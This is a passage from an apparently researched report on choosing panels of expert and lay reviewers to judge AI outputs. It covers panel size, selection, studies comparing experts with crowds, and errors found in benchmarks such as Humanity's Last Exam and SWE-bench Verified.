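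Expertise is therefore most valuable on the outputs that most lay reviewers get wrong. An expert who is right on 95% of the easy outputs in the table and 60% of the hard ones would be right 84.5% of the time overall. A panel of three such experts would reach 89%, and adding more would keep improving accuracy because each is above 50% on both kinds of output. An expert who did very well on the easy outputs but was right on only 40% of the hard ones would add little to what nine lay reviewers could achieve.

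### Choosing the best reviewers

The discussion so far has assumed that all panel members are equally skilled, but a developer can rank its reviewers and keep the best, as xAI may have done with its skills tests. Mannes, Soll and Larrick's *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) compares this strategy with using everyone and with relying on the single best person. In simulations and in 90 archival data sets, the average judgment of about five knowledgeable people was very accurate across a wide range of settings.

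Soll explains the result in Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, using a survey of professional economic forecasters. When the researchers picked economists at random, larger groups were always more accurate. When they ranked the economists by accuracy over the previous five quarters, the top ten were more accurate than the whole group, and adding more forecasters eventually made the average worse. The benefit of adding people also shrinks quickly. When Soll asks a class to guess the value of the nickels that would fit in a water bottle, one person is wrong by $45 on average, two people by $35 and three by $30. Going from ten people to 50 improves accuracy only as much as going from one to two.

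Relying on the single best performer is risky because last year's winner may have been lucky. Mannes, Soll and Larrick, in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an earlier draft with different data, give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists on a Wall Street Journal panel in the second half of 2005. His growth and inflation forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd. A developer that picks the top five reviewers doesn't need to know which of them is best, and their separate errors can partly cancel.

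In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri tested selection on a much larger scale, using an online game in which people manage imaginary football teams. Each week a manager names one footballer as captain and gets double points for his performance. The researchers ranked 61,635 managers using only their records from earlier seasons. They then treated each manager's choice of captain as a vote, and the captain with the most votes in a group became that group's choice.

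A randomly chosen manager's captains earned an average of 212 points over the season. The whole crowd's choices earned about 280, and a random group of 30 did about as well. Every group of top-ranked managers, up to the top 10,000, earned more than 300, even though 93% of the top 10,000 failed to reach 300 individually. Selecting better managers and combining their votes therefore both raised scores. The smallest groups had the most erratic results, which jumped as single managers joined.

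Goldstein and colleagues explain the decline in larger groups with a simple model. The best manager is right 80% of the time, the next slightly less often, and so on down towards 50%. Accuracy is highest with the top 61. The sixty-second manager is still better than a coin toss, but adding her vote dilutes those of better managers more than it helps. A group of thousands is less accurate than its best manager alone. The model gives every vote equal weight. If the developer knows how accurate each reviewer is, and the reviewers' errors are independent, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the reviewer's probability of being right. An expert who is right 85% of the time then gets 2.8 times the weight of a lay reviewer who is right 65% of the time, so it takes three such lay reviewers to outvote her.

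Selection works when reviewers differ in skill, the differences last, and the developer has enough scored work to detect them. Fantasy football meets these conditions because results arrive every week and some managers had played for six seasons. Few reviewers of AI outputs have a comparable record, because nobody learns whether most of their verdicts were right, and questions of taste may have no right answer.

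A developer can create a record of reviewers' accuracy with a test, but a short test mostly rewards luck. Suppose 300 reviewers all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the developer keeps those who score at least 17 out of 20. About 68 of them will pass. The developer will believe that this group is at least 85% accurate, but its accuracy at work will still be about 75%. On a test of 100 questions with the same 85% pass mark, only about three of the 300 would pass. Huang, Broomell and Golman argue similarly in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that weighting people's judgments by past performance can just add noise unless the estimates of skill are precise enough.

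Removing the worst reviewers may be easier than finding the best. Budescu and Chen's *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes scoring each person's contribution relative to the group and basing the forecast only on people whose contribution is positive. In a study of 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this method outperformed an unweighted average. A company might use the same idea to remove lay reviewers who click at random, then compare the experts with the lay reviewers who remain.

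Choosing reviewers for a trait other than tested accuracy, such as confidence, is riskier because the resulting panel's members may think alike. *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* found that the most confident people made the most similar judgments. In one task, pairs of them agreed 57.3% of the time, compared with 52.5% for pairs from a mixed group. In another, the figures were 60.7% and 59.6%. Not all of this extra agreement is a loss of diversity, because people who are right more often also agree more often.

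The five most accurate reviewers may not make the best panel of five, even when each reviewer's accuracy is known exactly. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate AI judges and replaced up to two members with weaker ones. The new panels made more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The removed models ranked between first and sixth, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The removed models were strong but tended to make the same errors. The gains were small, and the researchers used correct labels to find them. For human reviewers, the equivalent might be replacing one of three cardiologists with a pharmacist who scores slightly lower on the test.

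### How many outputs the panel reads

Everything above concerns accuracy on outputs that somebody reads. A smaller panel usually reads fewer, which matters most for rare failures. If a failure occurs in a fraction f of outputs, a random sample of N outputs contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 outputs, but only a 26% chance in 300. If experts read 300 outputs and find no example, the developer shouldn't conclude that the failure is rarer than one in 1,000, because even a failure rate of 1% would leave about a 5% chance that none of the 300 contained it.

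A reviewer who reads a faulty output must also recognise the fault. If she does so with probability s, f in the formula becomes f × s. Suppose that experts recognise this failure 90% of the time and read 300 outputs, while lay reviewers recognise it 30% of the time and read 3,000. The experts have a 24% chance of catching at least one example, and the lay reviewers have a 59% chance. With ten times as many readings, the lay reviewers are more likely to catch an example as long as they recognise more than about 9% of the failures they see. They may well exceed that rate if the failure is a chatbot insulting a user. For a subtle drug interaction, s could be close to zero, and then reading more outputs achieves almost nothing.

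Lay reviewers may also reject so many good outputs that the real failures they find are hard to pick out. If they wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, 3,000 readings will produce about 150 false alarms and, on average, one real failure. Someone, probably an expert, then has to check the 151 rejected outputs. This is much less work than reading all 3,000, but the developer needs to keep both lay reviewers and experts to do it.

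Voting can make detection worse. If each of three lay reviewers has a 30% chance of recognising a failure, a majority will do so only 22% of the time. If one rejection is enough to send the output for a closer look, the chance rises to 66%, but the share of good outputs sent for that look rises from 5% to 14%. With 3,000 lay verdicts to spend on a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, the developer could:

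- have one person read each of 3,000 outputs, with a 59% chance of catching at least one example;
- have three people read each of 1,000 outputs and act on any rejection, with a 48% chance;
- have three people read each of 1,000 outputs and take a majority vote, with a 19% chance.

These figures assume that the three reviewers miss faults independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, a second and third reading add even less. Li and colleagues cite a related result from Dorner and Hardt (2026) that, for some comparisons between two options, a developer with a large enough budget should label more items instead of labelling the same ones again.

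The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers read a random sample, but experts can instead test for failures they suspect. A pharmacist who suspects that the chatbot's answers omit kidney risks can ask it about ibuprofen for elderly patients who take diuretics. If the failure occurs in one in 50 of those conversations, 300 of them have a 99.8% chance of including at least one failure. Her knowledge makes up for the small number of readings, but only for failures she thinks to look for. A random sample can reveal failures that nobody expected if it is large enough and the reviewer can recognize them.

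## Accuracy of experts and lay reviewers on the same AI outputs

The measured gap in accuracy between experts and lay reviewers varies widely across studies. In one study, experts were about 40 percentage points more accurate than lay reviewers on the same articles. In another, people who claimed to be experts scored half a point lower than people who did not. The gap depends heavily on how researchers chose their experts and on who decided which verdicts were right.

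### Machine translation

To limit costs, the organisers of WMT, an annual competition between translation systems, relied mainly on crowd workers and researchers, with some translators, to rate the 2020 entries. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators rate the leading entries again. They used ten translations of each news text. Machines produced seven of the ten from English into German and eight from Chinese into English, and people produced the rest.

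Freitag and colleagues mainly promote a method in which professional translators mark every error in a sentence and grade its severity. Comparing those results with ordinary crowd ratings wouldn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups did different tasks. But the researchers also had professionals and crowd workers rate the same sentences on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect meaning and grammar, with the whole document in view. Six professionals and 276 crowd workers rated the German translations, and six professionals and 70 crowd workers rated the English ones.

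| Average score out of 6 | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Into German: two ordinary human translations | 5.26 | 5.03 |
| Into German: one human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Into German: seven machine translations | 5.00 | 3.68 |
| Into English: two human translations | 5.06 | 4.32 |
| Into English: eight machine translations | 5.01 | 3.98 |

The professionals and the crowd workers gave nearly the same scores to the ordinary human translations into German. However, the professionals scored the machine translations 1.35 points below the human ones, while the crowd workers scored them only 0.25 points below, apparently because they accepted faults that the professionals penalised. For translations into English, the crowd workers scored everything more generously, and the gap between their scores for human and machine translations almost vanished.

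This changed the rankings. The paraphrase in the table is a German translation that linguists reworded as much as they could. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine, while the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machines. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. Among the English translations, the professionals ranked the two human ones first and second. The crowd ranked them second and seventh, and gave first place to a machine translation that the professionals ranked seventh. However, the crowd's ten averages all lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so its order depends on hundredths of a point and is weak evidence that it preferred the machines.

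Besides their skill, the professionals had the advantage of giving each sentence three ratings, while the crowd gave one. The extra ratings may have made the professionals' rankings more stable, although each system's score covered at least 1,418 sentences or short passages, which cancels most of the noise from single ratings. The difference in the number of ratings can't explain the crowd's leniency.

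The small panel also read more than the large one. Each professional gave roughly 7,000 ratings of the German translations, while the average crowd worker gave about 51. A developer can therefore move to a small panel without reviewing fewer outputs, as long as it can pay for the experts' hours.

The systems date from 2020, so these scores are a poor guide to how well machines translate now, but the argument Freitag and colleagues draw from them is still relevant. They argue that inexperienced raters can tell good translations from bad when overall quality is low. As quality improves, the remaining faults get subtler, and the raters' noise and biases may obscure them. If that is right, a lay panel that worked well for an early chatbot could become less useful for a later one, even though the reviewers haven't changed.

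### Detecting AI-written articles

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested how well nine freelancers could tell whether a person or an AI had written an article. Unlike translation scores, their verdicts could be checked against a correct answer, because the researchers knew where each article came from. The researchers took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American, and had AI models write 150 counterparts from the same titles and subtitles. For each article, a reviewer gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of explanation. The researchers gave the reviewers no training and never told them which verdicts were wrong.

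The study measured how well people can tell that an AI wrote an article. AI authorship isn't itself a fault, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether people would notice an error such as a missing kidney warning.

All nine reviewers judged the first 60 articles, half of which GPT-4o wrote. Four of the nine either did not use AI or did not use it for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is barely better than chance. The other five, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, often used AI for writing or editing. They caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Average confidence was 4.0 in the first group and 4.4 in the second, so a developer could have learned very little about their accuracy by asking how sure they were.

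The four reviewers who did badly all had some relevant experience. One was a writer with a doctorate or professional degree, another did transcription and editing, and a third was an English tutor who also worked as a copywriter and author. The fourth worked in finance and used chatbots every day. According to their written explanations, reviewers in this group took fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. The experts knew which words AI models overused, and that human writers make more grammatical mistakes.

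Russell and colleagues first tested five people, and only one did well, a freelance editor who used AI daily. They then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds to the editor's, all of whom edited or wrote professionally and had experience of editing AI text. The recruits first judged five articles that most of the original reviewers had got wrong, and needed at least four right to continue. Five passed, though about one in five people would pass by guessing. Those five then judged the rest of the 60 articles and needed at least 54 right overall, which is practically impossible by luck. Four succeeded, so six of the ten recruits did not qualify despite their relevant experience.

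The four recruits qualified on the first 60 articles, so their scores on those articles are bound to be high, and the other four batches are a fairer test. Each batch had 30 human articles and 30 AI articles, and the AI articles became progressively harder to detect. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts $45 each to list the clues they relied on, then told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid those clues, a tactic known as humanization.

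| AI articles caught | Majority of five | Annotator 3 | Range of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86.7% | 90–96.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 80–100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 93.3% | 86.7–100% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 16.7% | 90–100% |
| o1-pro, humanized | 100% | 0% | 86.7–100% |

The experts' majority vote was wrong on one of the 150 AI-generated articles and none of the human-written ones. Individual experts did mistake human-written articles for AI-generated ones, and one expert did so for 30% of those in a batch.

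Annotator 3, a copyeditor with a master's degree who used ChatGPT every day, got 54 of the first 60 articles right, the minimum to qualify, and then all 60 in the next batch. But Annotator 3 took informality as a sign of a human writer, and o1-pro used more contractions and colloquial phrases than earlier models. A company with a single expert judge could easily have picked this person based on those scores and then passed every humanized article. An expert's accuracy can fall when the developer changes the model.

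The other four experts made up for Annotator 3's mistakes because they looked for different things. One noticed that AI models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another focused on the flow of an article, and another on whether quotations sounded natural. Over the last four batches, the five experts were individually right about 90% of the time. If five people with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be wrong on about two of the 240 articles, but the experts' majority was wrong on only one. Voting improved accuracy far more here than it has in most panels of AI judges.

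Nobody appears to have repeated this test with articles from newer models, so it isn't clear whether the same people could still detect them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested AI models as detectors instead. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. On a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, whereas the five human experts would cost $10,000 for the same number at $2 an article each.

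The two studies used different texts, and a researcher on the newer one works for a company that sells AI detection. Even so, a developer that needs this check may no longer need expert or lay reviewers.

### Professionals who had not practised the task

Most people are usually only 50–55% accurate at recognising AI text, according to *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026). The paper also cites an experiment by Richter and Larsson in which people recognised 67% of human texts but as few as 32% of AI texts. At the 32% low, readers labelled about two-thirds of texts human, whether a person or an AI had written them.

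Credentials in the subject of the text don't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes several tests of professionals:

- 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts in extracts resembling German academic work.
- 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI answers to newspaper readers' mental health questions from experts' answers.
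- Eight spine surgery faculty members and fellows could not tell which personal statements an AI had written for applicants to their own speciality.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance at judging who had written research abstracts.

A psychotherapist who can't tell whether an AI wrote some advice may still recognise bad advice, and the AI's answers may have been as good as the experts'. But the results show that expertise in a subject doesn't automatically make someone good at answering other questions about the same text. For example, psychotherapists would be the wrong experts for a developer to hire to check whether a chatbot sounds human.

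People may still have some idea of their own ability. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. As a group, they could not reliably distinguish human-written news from the output of any of six AI models. But people who reported more expertise were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. That would account for about 12% of the variation in accuracy, so self-reports might help to screen potential reviewers but are a poor basis for the final choice. Participants made only about two judgments each on average, so their individual accuracy scores must be very rough.

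### Judging empathy

Questions of tone and feeling are harder to score, because reviewers usually have no record to check against. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowd workers and AI models judged 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. People wrote the supportive replies, so the study did not cover AI outputs, but developers ask reviewers very similar questions about chatbots.

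The experts were three of the study's own authors: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They rated the replies on 21 questions, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unwanted advice. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats a large difference between two scores as worse than a small one. Between pairs of experts, the median across the 21 questions was 0.58. Between the crowd and the experts' median rating it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but the 21 figures in its results have a median of 0.33.)

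The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied that we all wish things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal difficulty as something that happens to everybody. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged her to say more or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay reviewers give credit for good intentions, while experts judge the actual wording.

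Panel size and training may explain some of the gap. In one of the four sets of conversations, a single crowd worker rated each reply, and in the others the crowd score was usually an average of only a few people's ratings. The researchers doubt that more crowd workers would have closed the gap, since the crowd's average still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Up to an hour of training with feedback was also not enough to make the single raters as consistent as the experts.

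In one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies, so their ratings could be compared with those of the crowd and the experts. On six of the nine questions with such ratings, the crowd agreed with them better than the experts did. The median kappa was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. This counts against the experts because some of the questions were about how a reply would make the person feel, which that person is normally best placed to judge.

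Another explanation, from Kumar and colleagues, is that crowd workers and people who receive support may both inflate their scores out of politeness. If both groups score near the top of the scale, they can agree without having noticed the same things. This explanation may be right, but the ratings can't show whether the crowd was too generous or the experts were too strict.

### Self-declared experts

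Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested the value of the kind of expertise a company might find on a freelancer's profile. Participants decided whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to several people, one specific person or nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Humans, not AI, wrote the comments, but the task resembles much data labelling. Each of the 73 participants read a 250-word explanation and worked through ten examples before judging 48 comments.

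| Group | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who listed skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Students chosen for strong results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

Listing a skill on the crowdsourcing site made no visible difference. Hartmann suspects that the site's category was too vague and that many people who chose it had never studied linguistics. The students did better than the crowd workers, even though English was not the students' first language and all the crowd workers were native speakers. With only seven students, the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped them. All the participants were women aged 20 to 27, so the averages may not apply to other workforces.

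Hartmann also tried to improve the results from the crowd by selecting the better reviewers. He combined the self-declared experts with the students, removed anyone who did worse than chance on comments that required reading the surrounding discussion, and kept the better half of the rest. The remaining 20 people averaged 78.5%. This is still below the students' average, even though it is probably too high because he selected people partly by their scores on the same comments.

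The 48 people in the combined group were right about 70% of the time on average, but their majority verdicts were right 86.2% of the time. The best participant, a student, was right 95.7% of the time, slightly ahead of the best AI model at 94.5%. A company that used testing to find a reviewer this accurate would not need a panel for this task.

Unverified expertise can also be expensive. The self-declared experts cost $41 per 100 comments, compared with $69 for the students. But Hartmann discarded the answers of 23 of the 41 experts, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 usable answers.

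Hartmann's result seems to conflict with the correlation that Loth and colleagues found between self-reported expertise and accuracy, but the two studies asked people for different things. Participants in a study of AI news have no obvious reason to exaggerate their expertise, while freelancers can get more work by adding skills to their profiles, and the reviewers that developers recruit have the same incentive.

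### When experts write the answer key

A comparison between experts and lay reviewers is unfair if experts also decide what counts as correct. Suppose that experts and lay reviewers are each right about 80% of outputs, and one expert's verdicts serve as the answer key. A lay reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the expert's will match the key on 68% of outputs (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). A second expert had the same training, so half of her mistakes are on the same outputs as the first expert's, and she will match the key on 80%. She appears 12 points more accurate than the lay reviewer only because she shares mistakes with the first expert.

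A reviewer who was always right would match the key only 80% of the time, the same as the second expert. Such a test can't show that lay reviewers are more accurate than the experts, even if they are. The studies therefore need to be grouped by the source of their reference verdicts.

| Study | How people qualified as experts | Source of the reference verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Passed a test | Researchers knew the origin of each article | Experts far ahead |
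| Tests of professionals in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* | Credentials | Researchers knew the origin of each text | Experts at or near chance |
| Loth and colleagues | Rated themselves | Researchers knew the origin of each text | Expertise moderately related to accuracy |
| Hartmann | Listed a skill | The author's own labels | No gap |
| Freitag and colleagues | Worked as translators | None for quality, but the origin was known | Experts separated human from machine work more clearly |
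| Kumar and colleagues | Academic careers | The experts' median rating | Crowd agreed weakly with the experts |
| Kumar and colleagues, one set of conversations | Academic careers | People who received the support | Crowd closer than the experts on six of nine questions |

The experts' large advantage in detecting AI articles can't come from the answer key, because no expert wrote the key. It is also the only result in the table from people who had to prove their skill at the same task before the researchers called them experts. Where people qualified as experts by credentials or self-description, and someone else knew the correct answers, their advantage was modest or absent.

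The empathy results are the most exposed to circularity. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that researchers should not treat expert ratings as the truth. They instead test whether another group agrees with the experts as closely as the experts agree with one another. This is a sensible test of whether a crowd can replace the three experts, but it doesn't show that the experts are right, and two of them had worked together as teacher and student.

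In the translation study, Freitag and colleagues used separate groups of professionals for the 0–6 ratings and the detailed error marking, so no translator's ratings were compared with her own error marking. The two groups could still share professional tastes, and might have ranked human translations first partly because they recognised and favoured the style of other translators. The error marking suggests this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In translations into German, machines lost about four times as many points for mistranslation as ordinary human translations did. A mistranslation changes the meaning of the text, which anyone who knows both languages can check.

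The study's claim that automatic scoring methods outperformed crowd workers needs more caution. It means that the automatic scores agreed better with the professional translators' error marking than the competition's original human ratings did. A scoring method that reproduced the translators' biases would therefore have done better in this comparison.

Hartmann also wrote his own answer key, but the circularity probably had little effect on his results. A colleague with expertise in linguistics labelled the comments separately and largely agreed with him (kappa 0.83). Participants' answers also revealed a weakness in his rules, which classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural although many people read them as generic. Accepting the alternative answer on the three affected comments raised the selected group's average only from 78.5% to 79.7%. Other expert-written keys may contain more serious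 errors.

For some outputs, researchers have no better answer key than expert opinion. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found that expert and lay judges preferred different literary writing, and no fact could have shown that either group was wrong. For medical answers and code, however, a researcher can often avoid this problem by creating the faults herself. She could collect ibuprofen replies that include the kidney warning, delete it from a random half of them, and see whether pharmacists or lay reviewers notice. She could also insert a bug into a working program and run it to confirm that it fails. Neither test would depend on the opinion of the experts being compared, but both would cover only the kinds of fault she thought to plant.

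## How often expert checkers are wrong

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. An expert who misreads a single chatbot reply gives one wrong verdict, but if she approves a wrong answer for a benchmark, every model that answers the question correctly loses a point and any model that repeats her mistake gains one. Approving a faulty automated test for code has the same effect. Running more models doesn't average out the error, because they are all graded against the same answer key. Experts' mistakes are also easiest to count in benchmarks, since auditors can recheck the same questions with more time and more people.

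### Three benchmarks that experts had approved

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data supplier Scale AI. According to the organisers' paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and supplied answers with detailed explanations. Reviewers with a graduate degree in the field reviewed each question one to three times, and the organisers and reviewers then approved the final selection. However, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a reviewer might lack the knowledge to answer a question and did not have to spend more than five minutes checking an answer.

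FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own AI agent and independent experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

The organisers, Phan and colleagues, report lower figures. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, so much of the gap between the organisers' estimate and FutureHouse's may come from the counting rule. FutureHouse had an incentive to show that its tool could find errors, and the organisers had one to defend their benchmark. Even on the organisers' figures, a model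 that agreed with the dissenting experts would lose a substantial number of points.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source Python software. The model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the automated tests that decide whether its fix works. In 2024, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept 500. Three engineers judged each problem independently. The review was meant to remove vague descriptions, tests that could fail because of the computer's set-up, and tests so specific that they rejected correct fixes.

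Many faulty tests survived the original expert review. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested. The remaining seven had other faults.

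FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the set's publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026. Together, these were 42% of the original 350. The hardest section had errors in 19 of its 50 problems, which was no worse than the other sections. Epoch describes the problems as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians", but doesn't say there how many people vetted each problem or whether they solved it themselves.

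Not every correction necessarily concerned a wrong answer. A month earlier, Epoch AI had announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. Some of the faults behind the 42% were therefore probably less serious. The corrections raised models' scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to the aggregator Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A customer relying on the uncorrected scores could still have compared the models fairly well, but would have underestimated how good they were at mathematics.

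### Why 59% is not the experts' error rate

It would be a mistake to conclude that expert engineers get 59% of their verdicts wrong. The same 82 faulty problems give very different percentages depending on the denominator:

| Denominator | Number of problems | Share that the 82 represent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that o3 often failed | 138 | 59% |
| All problems in SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 16% |
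| All faulty problems the engineers reviewed, if they also rejected 1,000 others | 1,082 | 8% |

The last row gives the false acceptance rate, but the 1,000 is invented because OpenAI doesn't say in its audit how many of the 1,199 problems it dropped in 2024 were really faulty. The true rate could also be higher, since OpenAI left the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently out of the audit.

Even 8% would be the rate for three engineers together. If one objection was enough to exclude a problem and the engineers missed faults independently, each could have missed 42% of the faults while the three together missed only about 7%. If they tended to miss the same faults, a much lower individual rate would produce the same result.

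OpenAI's choice of problems also means that its audit provides good evidence of false rejections but very little about false acceptances. A test that rejects correct code makes a model fail, so it is likely to be among the 138 audited, but one that accepts broken code is likely to be among the other 362 because the model appears to succeed.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. According to NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. That figure covers the whole public set, not only tasks that models had failed.

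Humanity's Last Exam had a selection problem before any human reviewed its questions. Contributors first tried each question on several AI models, and it normally went forward only if the models failed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, some of which may have been revisions of the same question, and about 13,000 produced questions for human review. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the contributor's answer was wrong in 5% of the attempts, or 3,500. A model that answered one of these questions correctly would appear to have failed it, so nearly all 3,500 would go forward. Wrong answers would then make up about 27% of the 13,000. Ríos also blames the selection rule for the high error rate.

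A developer creates the same problem whenever it sends experts only the outputs that an automatic check marked as failures. As the model improves, a larger share of those failures come from mistakes in the check.

This is also why some faults stayed hidden until models improved. If 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are effectively unsolvable and the faults are spread evenly over easy and hard problems, a model that could otherwise fix 10% of the problems scores 8.4%, and nobody is likely to notice the difference. A model that could otherwise fix 95% scores only about 80%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the slow progress.

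Faulty tests can also reward the wrong ability. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained information from the software's release notes, including the parameter's name. A model that was equally good at programming but hadn't seen the notes in training would probably have failed.

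### Too little time and the wrong specialty

Some of these faults are weak evidence about expertise, because the experts had little chance to use it. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also attributes the errors partly to reviewers spending only a few minutes on each question and not having to verify the answer fully. The organisers mainly intended the first round of review to help contributors write precise questions with a single answer, so a reviewer could do that job well and still approve a wrong answer.

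Checking the 13,000 questions properly, with two reviewers each spending an hour on every question, would have taken 26,000 hours. At Mercor's advertised $95 an hour, that would have cost about $2.5 million, or five times the benchmark's $500,000 prize fund for contributors. Five-minute reviews would have cost about $206,000. A developer could save most of the $2.5 million by giving every question a short review and reserving the full hour for questions on which the reviewer and contributor disagree, but only if the short review is good enough to reveal disagreements.

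Specialists also run into questions outside their specialty. One published example from Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers list it under ecology, but someone can earn a doctorate in ecology without studying hummingbird muscles. Reviewers chose submissions in their own domain, which helps, but a domain such as biology is still very broad.

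The limits of each expert's specialty matter more as a panel gets smaller. Suppose a developer hires twenty physicians to check medical answers, and none of them is a dermatologist. A cardiologist may have to grade advice about a rash. She will do better than most lay reviewers, and she may know when to look something up, but the developer shouldn't assume she is as accurate as she would be on heart failure. Hiring specialists in twenty different fields solves the problem only if each answer reaches the right specialist, and then the panel may have nobody else who can catch that specialist's mistakes.

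### Answers that sound right

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam received each question with the contributor's answer and a detailed explanation. Finding a flaw in an explanation is usually quicker than solving the problem, but the reviewer is also more easily misled. Research on persuasive but wrong answers generally finds that people are more likely to accept them when the explanation is convincing.

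AI outputs may be particularly hard for experts to check. Mathematicians often judge how much to trust a proof partly by how its author uses technical terms. A student who misunderstands the subject will usually misuse its vocabulary too, but a language model can use the vocabulary perfectly in a proof that doesn't work. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid describes how difficult it was to check such results for First Proof, a project that evaluates AI-written mathematics. The mistakes were ones he would hardly expect from a person who understood all the words. For its second round, the project planned to pay mathematicians to review the entries anonymously.

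Abouzaid's account is one mathematician's experience and gives no error rate. But it suggests that a checker's skill with human work may not carry over fully to AI outputs, because checkers learn which passages need a second look from the mistakes that people make.

A developer can reduce this risk by asking the expert to write down what a good answer needs before she sees the AI's answer. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist could list what a safe reply must mention, including the kidney risk, before reading the chatbot's reply. This might add a minute or two for a short medical answer, but it may be impossible for a proof that took weeks to write.

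### Reviewers who consult an AI

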